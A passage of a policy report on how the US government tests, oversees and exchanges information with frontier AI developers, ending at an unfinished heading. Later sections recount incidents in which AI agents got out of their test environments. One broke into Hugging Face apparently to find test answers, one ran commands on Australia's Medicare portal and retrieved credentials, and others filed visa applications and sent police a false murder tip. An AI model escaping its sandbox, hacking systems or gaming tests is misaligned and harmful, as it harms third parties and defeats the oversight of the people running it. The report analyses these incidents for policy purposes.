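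VandeHei goes further and calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the best models. He cites the tens of thousands of people who work at its headquarters and the code-breaking done there. But most of them don't test AI models, and his claim is hard to reconcile with CAISI's 40 evaluations. CAISI couldn't match the NSA's resources, but Congress and the White House could change that for much less than the cost of building a second NSA.

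The code-breaking argument is stronger. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told both the NSA and CAISI in 2026 that their models were progressing faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies hadn't broken it but thought they might with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause that work, though VandeHei couldn't establish whether they all did. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and Cairncross's office said publicly that the recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. Few people outside the NSA could have judged how close the companies were to breaking encryption.

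### The case for a civilian tester

OpenAI called for the government to strengthen CAISI in the week Trump signed the order, and later asked policymakers to increase CAISI's funding. Its view deserves somewhat less weight because a company would naturally prefer a tester with a small budget and no power to block a release. But OpenAI has given its models to CAISI since 2024, so it knows better than most how useful the testing is.

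Lori Trahan, the House Democrat who later criticised the Super Intelligence Force, is co-sponsoring the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put oversight of the most advanced models under a civilian-led framework. She argues that the work belongs "in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Being open to question matters for accuracy as well as democracy, because testing AI models is a young field and evaluators often make mistakes, such as giving a model too little time or the wrong tools and concluding that it can't do something. Even a graduate student can spot such an error when testers publish their methods, but in a classified test it could go unnoticed for years.

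A civilian tester can also cover more kinds of harm. The classified test measures hacking, but a model could help someone make a poison or be easy for criminals to trick. CAISI's agreements cover national security risks generally, and it can recruit a biologist for one project and a bank fraud expert for the next. Foreign customers might also trust its findings more. A hospital group in Munich choosing between an American model and a French one has reason to be wary of an NSA endorsement.

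Still, a civilian agency isn't automatically independent. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that officials would tone down findings to please the AI companies. Others thought that being closer to Trump might bring the centre more attention and money. Both could easily happen. A tester whose budget and director depend on the White House might find it hard to publish unfavourable results about a company the president likes, even if it handles no classified information.

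Companies now also hire outside firms to evaluate their models, and Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asked what role that leaves for government testing. One answer is that a company can limit what a hired evaluator sees or end the contract, while a government tester doesn't depend on the company's fees. But under the current agreements CAISI also needs the company's permission, so the difference is smaller than it should be.

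### The FAS proposal

The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group in Washington, published a proposal in October that would change the process without taking the decision away from the security agencies. Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by Mingyan Liu, objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert placed to catch an error. (This relies on the broader reading of "such a determination".)

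Liu would have the defence department appoint independent assessors from federally funded research centres. These are non-profits that work mainly for the government, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. They already have secure buildings and technical staff. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. The assessors would test the models, but cleared officials would still make the decisions. The government already checks the security of commercial cloud services in much the same way through its FedRAMP programme.

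In the example above, Lincoln Laboratory might run the test in the first half of March and send the result to the NSA director by the 20th. If he then decided that a model with a low score was covered, at least one group of technical people outside his agency would know and could ask why. The extra step would take time, but Liu thinks the delay is manageable because the centres already have contracts with the defence department.

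The proposal deals better with mistakes than with institutional bias. Liu counts the centres' past work with the agencies that run the test as an advantage, and it would make the assessment faster. But the defence department, which includes the NSA, would choose and pay the assessors. They would probably tell the NSA if its test was badly designed, but be less willing to say that the test shouldn't be secret. Letting the energy department or NIST choose some of the assessors would help.

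Liu also wants NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners. A small electricity company that wants early access to a powerful model currently cannot tell whether it qualifies, and large firms with connections in Washington have an advantage. This is the easier half of the proposal, since criteria such as "supplies power to at least 100,000 homes and has staff who can install repairs" would reveal nothing useful to an enemy.

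### Which tests need to be secret

An agency can publish a test's result while keeping the questions secret, or share the result with the developer but not the public. The table shows a reasonable way to decide what to publish, share or keep secret, based on what an attacker could learn.

| Test | What full publication would give away | Suitable tester | What to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking with unrepaired flaws, or against copies of military networks | The flaws, or what American spies and soldiers care about | NSA | That the test took place, and a rough grade |
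| Breaking encryption now in use | A method that other states could copy | NSA | A warning to replace the encryption |
| Help with nuclear weapons | Weapon design information | Energy department laboratories | A rough grade |
| Help with making a virus or a poison | Missing steps in a recipe | CAISI with health and weapons specialists | The method in outline, and the result |
| Hacking exercises based on flaws that makers have repaired | The questions, which developers could use in training | CAISI | The method and scores, without the questions |
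| Resistance to tricks that defeat safeguards | Tricks that still work | CAISI | Everything, once the developer has fixed them |
| Whether an AI agent keeps to its instructions | Very little | CAISI and outside researchers | Everything |

Only the first three rows clearly need classification. Test questions often have to stay private anyway, because a model trained on the answers will get a misleadingly high score, but civilian testers can keep them private without classifying them. In July, NIST announced a testing platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

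Tests of agents benefit most from openness. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that older methods only check the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight. An agent could do that with someone else's credit card, and testers would have to read every step it took to find out. Outside researchers can help if testers publish the records.

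The CAISI agreements could already support most of this division, since they allow classified testing and let other agencies take part. In the simplest arrangement, a company would go to CAISI first, and CAISI would bring in the NSA or the energy department for the classified parts. The NSA would still judge how dangerous a model's hacking ability is. CAISI would need more money and a permanent director, and officials would have to let it publish again.

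Keeping the threshold secret is harder to justify than keeping the hacking test secret. An adversary might learn something from an exact score, but would learn very little from a plain description such as "can break into a well-defended company network without human help". With that description, developers would know when to call the government, and Congress could judge whether the threshold is sensible. A developer could use the description to keep its model just below the threshold, but the programme is voluntary, so a company can already avoid the government by not taking part.

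## How do the military's responsibilities overlap with the intelligence agency's?

As NSA director, General Joshua Rudd decides which AI models count as covered frontier models. He works for the Secretary of War because the NSA is part of the defence department, and he reports to the director of national intelligence because the NSA is an intelligence agency. He also heads US Cyber Command, the military command that defends the armed forces' networks and attacks those of enemies.

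Defence ministries generally have two roles in AI security: they protect their own systems, including any AI in them, and they buy AI and decide how to use it. The US defence department has a third role because it contains the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence agency. These roles can conflict. As a buyer, the department can drop a company that won't accept its terms, but the NSA needs that company's goodwill because it can't force private developers to accept its help.

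### One general, two organisations

Cyber Command started work in 2010 at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters, and the NSA's director has always led it. *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the two still share resources and a campus. They differ mainly in what they do inside foreign networks, where the NSA usually wants to gather information undetected and Cyber Command may want to cause damage.

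Suppose NSA analysts have been reading files on a foreign server for two years, and thieves start using it to store an American company's model weights. Cyber Command could wipe the server in an afternoon, but the analysts would lose their source. One person in charge of both organizations can settle this the same day, while two separate leaders might have to take the dispute to the Secretary of War, giving the thieves time to make more copies. Supporters of a single leader also point out that Cyber Command relies on the NSA's people and tools and would need years to build its own.

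Opponents say that a quick decision may be a bad one if nobody has to argue the other side before someone neutral. They also think the job is too big for one person. The NSA alone is thought to employ more than 30,000 people, according to Kommersant, a Russian newspaper relaying a Washington Post report. A panel appointed by President Obama recommended a split in 2013, but he kept the arrangement. Congress later barred the Pentagon from ending it until defence leaders certified that doing so wouldn't unacceptably reduce Cyber Command's effectiveness.

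AI has strengthened the workload argument. Since June, Rudd has had to judge new models, share the lead on security partnerships and a risk strategy, and reorganise the NSA. The shared post also adds to the NSA's conflict of interest as both judge and customer, because Cyber Command would probably want to use any model good enough at hacking to be "covered". Splitting the posts would only partly fix this, since a separate NSA director would still want the model for spying.

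It's unclear how Rudd's reorganisation will affect the relationship. According to MeriTalk's *Sutton*, two groups are also studying whether the armed forces need a separate cyber service. That question is mostly about who recruits and trains the specialists, and the same general could still command them and run the NSA.

### Where the duties meet

On a secret navy network, the navy runs the computers, Cyber Command directs their defence, and the NSA director can order repairs because the network is a national security system. If an AI tool on that network starts leaking files, Rudd could be involved both as head of Cyber Command and as NSA director. The overlap is fairly harmless here because everyone works for the same department and has the same goal.

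Responsibility is harder to assign for commercial AI on government systems. Anthropic supplies the Claude models that the Pentagon uses, and cloud companies and the department test them before use. After that, Anthropic can't change the models or see what users type. This protects military secrets, but it also keeps Anthropic from noticing misuse as it normally would. Anthropic caught the GTG-1002 hackers in its own records, which it couldn't do on a classified network. The Pentagon's version records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't read the scores, and the monitoring can't block anything. Someone in the government has to review the scores, and it isn't obvious whether that should be the unit using the model, Cyber Command or the NSA.

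A company might rent one hall of a data centre to the army and the next to a bank, and use a third to train its own model. Federal rules cover the army's hall, but a technician with a pass to the whole site, or a fire in the shared power supply, could affect all three. In NSPM-11, Trump said that the security partnerships could include protecting "our Nation's data centers", without limiting this to the ones that hold government work.

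### Could AI developers get the help that defence contractors get?

Defence contractors already deal with both the military and intelligence sides of the department. If a firm that makes radar parts needs to see secret designs, a defence agency vets the firm and its staff. The NSA offers the firm free tools, such as a service that blocks connections to known malicious web addresses. The firm's contract obliges it to report cyber incidents that affect sensitive military information, normally within 72 hours. The NSA works with these firms through its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which coordinates the sharing of threat information with companies (Smith, 2026, *NSA Selects David Imbordino, Holly Baroody to Lead Cybersecurity Directorate*).

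The White House listed "technical support similar to that given to Defense Industrial Base partners" among the things that AI companies might receive. Several things would have to change before this was worth much to them:

- **Who qualifies.** A contractor gets help because it holds a military contract or sensitive military information. Many leading developers have such contracts, but their most valuable secret is their own model, and the existing duties don't protect it.
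- **What the help is.** The free tools suit a 40-person machine shop with no security team. A large AI company can already block bad web addresses, so it needs warnings about foreign recruiters, mock thefts, and advice on guarding weights.
- **Vetting.** The government clears people to see government secrets, and model weights aren't government secrets. AI companies also employ many foreign citizens, who generally can't get clearances. Checking them would need a new process and probably a new legal basis.
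- **What the company owes.** A contractor accepts reporting duties and inspections in its contract. A "willing" AI developer has promised nothing of the kind.

NSPM-11 depends on Congress for funding. It is also uncertain whether the NSA office will survive, because Matishak reports that nobody had settled the Collaboration Center's place in the new structure.

A company that gets security help because it supplies the military could also lose that help if the military drops it, even though foreign spies would still want its AI model.

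### Why the Pentagon dropped Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage terms for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

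In autumn 2025, the Pentagon wanted Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI could do for surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

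On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Amodei's team that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that no supplier would have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. Otherwise, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services as essential to national security. The two threats seem contradictory, since one treats Anthropic as a risk and the other treats it as essential.

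Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth said no military contractor could do business with the company. On 3 March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. The next morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about their draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

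The Defence Department's intelligence officials seem to have had little say. The department's rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence before a designation like this. Hegseth's advisers relied on an analysis from the chief information officer and a four-page memo by Michael, who runs research and engineering. A defence counterintelligence agency had spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before clearing it for top secret work.

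### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the two laws have different routes of appeal. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, and she found nothing to suggest that Anthropic would. The government had dropped its claim that the company could access a deployed model and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its only remaining ground was its distrust of a company that had criticised it in public. Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

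The appeals court in Washington refused to pause the other designation in April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military supplies during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act refers to "any person" who may manipulate a system, and Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority decided the person needn't intend harm. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, as she thought this law also required malice.

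The majority was right that a company can influence a model it can no longer access, because training determines what the model refuses to do, and a refusal in the middle of an operation could cost lives. Its evidence was weaker. One example was a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), but the CDC was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had since resolved the problem. The majority's reasoning would also apply to any company that trains a model to refuse anything. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, asks whether a logistics firm that won't send its staff into a war zone without protection would also count as a supply-chain risk.

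The Pentagon's supporters have a reasonable point about control. Thayer (2026), writing for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. Michael claimed that Anthropic had wanted officers to telephone for permission when they needed an exception, which no commander would accept in the middle of a battle. These objections are a good reason to buy another company's model, but they don't explain why a firm that makes army boots should have to stop using Claude for its payroll, as Hegseth's February announcement implied.

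Lin has permanently blocked that wider ban, but the designation under the other law remains in force for defence contracts. According to Mondaq, contractors don't have to remove Claude until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse thinks this one probably will, because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

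### What Trump wrote into NSPM-11

Trump signed NSPM-11 in June, between the designation and the rulings. It doesn't mention Anthropic, but both experts who assessed it for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen and Horowitz, connected it to the dispute. Under one clause, no supplier may be able to disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or to materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

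Requiring official approval for changes makes sense for a model that runs on a company's own servers, because the company could otherwise switch it off or replace it overnight. The requirement matters less for a copy already on a classified network, which Anthropic can't change or switch off. It could also slow down repairs. If a developer finds that a simple trick makes its model reveal secrets, it may need official approval before it can change the version that soldiers are using.

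The clause also doesn't protect agencies from their own government. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June because of the government's export controls.

The other clause, on ending contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, also covers subcontractors. Agency heads can end a contract "for convenience", which normally means paying for work already done, or "for default", which treats the company as having broken the contract. Trump didn't say how many incidents make a pattern, or how a company could dispute the finding. Crowell & Moring read the clause as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Taken literally, the clause would also cover a company that helped an agency spy on Americans unlawfully, because the policy forbids that too.

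The waivers last up to a year and cover urgent operations, testing and threat warnings, so Trump evidently expected that the government would sometimes need a company it had dropped. Nguyen thinks the clauses establish who controls a deployed system but not who decides which uses are acceptable, and he wants Congress to decide.

### Does a company keep helping after the government punishes it?

Anthropic kept helping the government with security voluntarily for at least the first several months after the government blacklisted it. In April, while the designation that the Washington court later upheld was in force, Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos, its newest model, before releasing it to outside companies, and later gave government partners access. It told the California court that it had committed substantial resources to securing critical software, at no cost to national security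 customers. News reports in the court record said the NSA started using Mythos at about the same time. The NSA is part of the defence department, and the rest of the department was under orders to remove Anthropic's products.

Kommersant also reported later that Anthropic sent engineers to the NSA in June to adapt Mythos to the agency's work. The newspaper named no source, so this claim is weaker than the court evidence. Anthropic also commented on the draft testing framework that summer. The appeals judges knew that the government was still working with the company, and they considered the work limited.

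The punishment interrupted some work. In March the National Nuclear Security Administration, which had been working with Anthropic on nuclear risks since 2024, sent the company stop-work orders, though it isn't clear whether they covered that project. The Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA, told staff to block Anthropic's tools. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that his department was ending all use of the company's products. Five weeks later he was warning bankers about Mythos while his department tried to get access to it.

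Anthropic also had unusual reasons to keep helping. It wants protection from foreign thieves, has campaigned for AI safety for years, and was arguing in two courts that it was no threat to national security. Refusing to brief officials on a dangerous model would have damaged its case. A company with less at stake might have done only what the law required.

The effect on other developers may matter more, and it will be harder to see. According to *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026), Anthropic now argues that the Washington ruling exposes any American company to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Developers have also seen the government use the CDC's problem, which Anthropic had fixed, as evidence that Anthropic's model was dangerous. Michael, who wrote the memo against Anthropic, is now in charge of building the system AI companies will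 use to report breaches and other incidents. A lawyer at a rival company would have good reason to ask who will read those reports and whether they could be used in a contract dispute.

The department could make this easier by keeping its contracts with developers separate from its work to protect them. Its lawyers could promise that it won't use incident reports in contract decisions, and agency heads could approve the waiver for threat warnings in advance, for every developer. Then an analyst who learned on a weekend that someone was stealing a company's model weights could warn the company without first checking whether it was in a dispute with the Pentagon.

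## What do governments and AI companies tell each other?

An AI company can usually tell before anyone else when something has gone wrong with one of its models, while governments know more about foreign spies and hackers. But US federal law requires very little information sharing between them, so most sharing is voluntary.

Suppose an AI company notices that 40 new accounts are all asking its model about one brand of hospital infusion pump. That's odd, but the users could be students. Meanwhile, the NSA has seen a foreign hacking group buy six of the same pumps. Neither fact means much alone, but someone who knew both would warn hospitals that day.

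### What a government can offer

Governments can warn AI companies about threats, but the warnings tend to lose their useful details once they leave classified settings. Help with vetting staff is harder for a company to get elsewhere. An employer can check a job applicant's degree and criminal record, but it can't find out that he has met repeatedly with a foreign intelligence officer. An agency might know about the meetings but could rarely show its proof, so the company would be rejecting him for reasons he can't see or dispute. He may never find out if the agency has confused him with another man of the same name.

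Joint exercises are relatively cheap and reveal few secrets. In 2024, CISA ran two with AI companies, in which officials and engineers talked through a hypothetical attack on an AI system. The main benefit is probably that participants learn whom to contact in a real attack.

Governments can also act against distillation in ways that companies can't. A developer can close the fake accounts a rival uses to copy its model, but the rival will open more. Officials can complain to the rival's government or restrict its supply of American chips.

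### The channels

CISA's main channel for exchanging information with AI companies is its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, published in January 2025. CISA describes it as a guide for AI providers, developers and adopters on "voluntarily sharing" cybersecurity information with the agency and its partners. A company that finds an attack can look up which details would help and what CISA will do with them. CISA wrote the playbook mainly with attacks on AI systems in mind, so a company whose own model has broken into somebody else's network may not think to use it.

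The NSA deals with companies through its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center and the partnerships with "willing" firms that Trump ordered in June. Outsiders can't see which firms have joined or what they have learned. In June 2025 a bipartisan group in the House introduced the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which would have required the NSA's AI centre to write a playbook for protecting advanced AI from theft by foreign states. CISA's public list of AI guidance includes work by that centre but no such playbook. The bill wouldn't have required companies to follow the playbook or report thefts, so its value would have depended on how much the NSA was willing to reveal.

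### The law on sharing cyber information

American companies that share technical details of attacks rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the Act's main protections are that companies face less liability for sharing, lawyers' advice stays privileged, and nobody can obtain the shared details through a freedom of information request. The Act also lets competitors share information about threats without breaking antitrust law, which is useful when one firm is copying from several developers at once.

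The Act protects AI companies from lawsuits over sharing information, but not from lawsuits over the incident itself. If a company reports that its model broke into a hospital's systems, the hospital can still sue over the break-in. A company that reports to the government also generally gets the liability protection only if it goes through the Department of Homeland Security, which in practice means CISA. Congress let the president choose another agency to receive reports as well, but ruled out the defence department, including the NSA. So an AI company that shares an attacker's details with the NSA first may lose protection it would have had by going to CISA.

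Congress has also renewed the Act only for short periods. When it lapsed on 30 September 2025, its liability protections stopped applying to new exchanges, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Lawmakers then revived it for about two months, but Cybersecurity Dive noted that firms that had stopped sharing might not start again with another deadline so close. A later extension ran to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*, and the latest runs to 11 December.

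The House has passed a defence bill that would renew the Act until 2035 and add a definition of AI. Thirty-five business associations support the renewal, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. But the Senate failed to start debate on its own version in July, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the defence bill's future as uncertain now that Democrats are about to take over both chambers. Meanwhile, company lawyers have to decide whether to share information such as lists of suspicious addresses without knowing if the Act will be renewed.

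### Why companies hold back

Liability is probably the strongest reason for companies not to report incidents to governments. In October 2026 Anthropic told the Philadelphia police that one of its models had sent them a false tip about a murder. *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (Geo News, 2026) notes that knowingly giving police a false report is a misdemeanour in Pennsylvania, although the law refers to "a person". The police did not publicly threaten to prosecute, but lawyers at rival companies would have noticed that Anthropic had volunteered the evidence.

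Companies also worry about revealing trade secrets. To explain how a model got out of a test, a company has to describe the test, the model and the safeguards it had removed, all of which rivals would like to know. Foreign customers, such as a bank in Frankfurt that pays for an American model, may also wonder whether their prompts could end up with the NSA. Even a company that shares only the records of obvious hackers may find it hard to prove that it shares nothing else.

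Several agencies may also ask a company for an account of the same theft. Every request takes engineers away from the repair, and if two accounts differ slightly, someone will ask why. After the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, a company may wonder whether a frank report could be used as evidence against it.

### Why agencies hold back

When agencies share intelligence with AI companies, they worry mostly about exposing their sources, and classification rules make them cautious even when the risk is small. They give less thought to fairness between competitors. Suppose the NSA learns that a foreign service has tampered with one supplier's network equipment, and two of the five largest AI companies use it. If the agency warns only those two, they can switch suppliers while a smaller company, which the agency didn't know was a customer, keeps buying the equipment. If it warns everyone, the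 supplier may lose its business over a suspicion it can't rebut.

Companies with cleared staff and offices near Washington tend to hear more than a start-up with 30 people. A public warning like the September advisory on distillation gives every company the same information, but the agencies have to leave out anything they can't make public. An agency can also reveal a company's secrets by accident. If it tells OpenAI about an attack it learned about from Anthropic's logs, OpenAI may be able to work out what happened to Anthropic.

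### Hugging Face noticed first

In July 2026, during a test of its hacking ability, an OpenAI agent used an unknown flaw in the test environment to reach the internet. Over five days it broke into several outside computers on its way into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. It was apparently looking for the test answers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, presumably without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its August technical report.

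OpenAI had the logs, but it learned of the hack after Hugging Face, the victim, did. If Hugging Face had kept quiet, as many hacked companies do, OpenAI might have taken much longer to look.

Hugging Face's openness also led OpenAI and Anthropic to check their older tests. Anthropic began on 23 July and by the next day had found that its models had broken into three organisations during hacking tests, some of which dated back to April. It tried to notify all three on Monday 27 July but could reach only two. Fortune (2026) reported that none of the three had noticed anything. No law required either company to search its records, and Anthropic moved quickly, so these July cases are the best evidence for leaving notification to the companies.

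### The Medicare portal

OpenAI did much worse in Australia. In June it asked an unreleased model that lacked the safeguards of its public products to find out how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in the state of Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics, but on 18 June it found a way to run commands on the server behind the statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records.

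OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which is based on almost 100 pages of official emails and messages. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, in an email to an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving a detailed account. Citing the Guardian, the same blog reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, earlier in September and didn't mention the breach.

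OpenAI's email was inaccurate despite the extra month. It said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords. In its apology on 28 September, which IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces at length, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. By then, an adviser had repeated the earlier version in a briefing for the minister. The flaw also stayed open for about five weeks after OpenAI recorded the incident, so anyone else who found it could have used it.

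Officials then took nine days to tell each other about the flaw. Staff at Services Australia checked the inbox once a day and opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. After the weekend, on 15 September, they confirmed the flaw, rated the incident "low" in impact, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's signals intelligence agency) and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute were told on 19 September. A minister's aide had suggested sending the institute some advice, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

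The intelligence agency was useful because it contacted OpenAI's Australian staff the day after it heard and helped to arrange a call with the company's security team in San Francisco. A simple equivalent of CISA's exercises could be to send that inbox a fake warning and time the response. If officials had done this, they would have discovered the problem in a day or two.

Services Australia also wanted OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without its consent, and to be bound by the same rule itself. The portal was already offline, so there was less reason for secrecy than if the flaw had still been open. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach a few days later and said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the government's investigation would also look into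 why its own systems had missed the intrusion.

### Visa applications and a false murder tip

Anthropic's later incidents did less damage. One of its test models submitted a visa application through a public form on the State Department's website in May and 19 more in August, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays an Axios report. All 20 were incomplete, so the department didn't process them. Anthropic gave an example, without naming the agency, in which a model couldn't use the practice version of a government form, so it found the real website and submitted the form there.

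The August applications came after Anthropic had started looking for models that had got out of their tests. It checked hacking tests first, because the danger seemed greatest there, and then tests that allowed models on the internet. That order was sensible, but it meant nobody noticed the ordinary tests going wrong for several more weeks.

Anthropic found these cases in late September. It told the State Department on Thursday 8 October and the Super Intelligence Force the next day, according to PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026), a report on an opinion site. The Philadelphia police also heard about the murder tip that week. Their spam filter had caught it, but they called the delay "unacceptable".

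| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told those affected | From knowing to telling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face had already announced the break-in on 16 July | – |
| Anthropic models break into three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, reaching two of the three | 3 days |
| OpenAI model enters the Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | At least 29 days |
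| Anthropic model sends police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 days |
| Anthropic model submits visa applications | May and August | Late September | 8 October | One to two weeks |

The longest delays came before the companies discovered the incidents. According to the dates in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), 72 days passed between the Philadelphia tip and Anthropic's discovery of it, and another nine before the call to the police. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 55 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. Reporting rules mostly affect the time between discovery and reporting.

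The dates also don't show when American officials heard about most of these cases. Anthropic briefed the White House in October, but some of those affected asked the company not to name them, so the public can't tell which federal, state and local agencies were involved. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that OpenAI confirmed in September that its agents had interfered with websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

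### The White House Accord

On 29 September, five days after news of the Medicare breach spread, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It's voluntary, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises it as a deal on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies agreed to four layers of checks:

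1. They will monitor their models during training and use, and make sure the models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team will check that the monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will check the same things.
4. A committee of independent board members will oversee the work and receive the reports.

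None of the four layers involves telling a victim or a government. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the accord's wording, including a promise to make sure that the companies "promptly" identify and resolve problems. If OpenAI had followed all of this in August, its monitoring team would have found the Medicare breach, its engineers would have changed the test, and its board committee would have read a report, but nobody would have had to tell Australia.

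The first layer could still have helped more than any reporting rule. If OpenAI had been monitoring its training runs properly in June, it might have caught the model the same day, or stopped it. But each company chooses its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories didn't agree on a single way of testing, so a weak monitoring system could pass if the audit was also weak.

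### "Not optional"

The Super Intelligence Force went further on 9 October, the day it heard about the visa applications. Its members said companies must disclose incidents immediately and repair the harm, calling this "not optional". They didn't name a law that requires it or a penalty for refusing. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*, a Bloomberg report, says officials were "now requiring" notification, but without a legal basis, this amounts to a strong request. Companies still have good reasons to comply, because the task force's leaders can influence contracts and consumer protection cases.

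Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, is considering mandatory reporting. He said on 17 October that the government should be "the cop on the beat", and he cited the visa applications as an example of why officials were considering it, according to MeriTalk (2026). His group must also review the government's current reporting systems and recommend improvements "under existing authorities", in the words of Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. That may rule out the most useful change, a general duty on AI companies to report, which would probably need an act of Congress.

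Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, larger companies in 16 critical infrastructure sectors will have to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours. The final rule will probably take effect in early 2027, according to The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). The law fits the Anthropic cases from July badly because it puts the duty to report on the company that suffers the incident. The victims in those cases hadn't noticed anything, so they would have had nothing to report, and the company that knew wouldn't clearly have had a duty to tell anyone.

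California passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, but the definition mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. A model that runs commands on a statistics server in Canberra probably wouldn't count.

### What a mandatory rule would have changed

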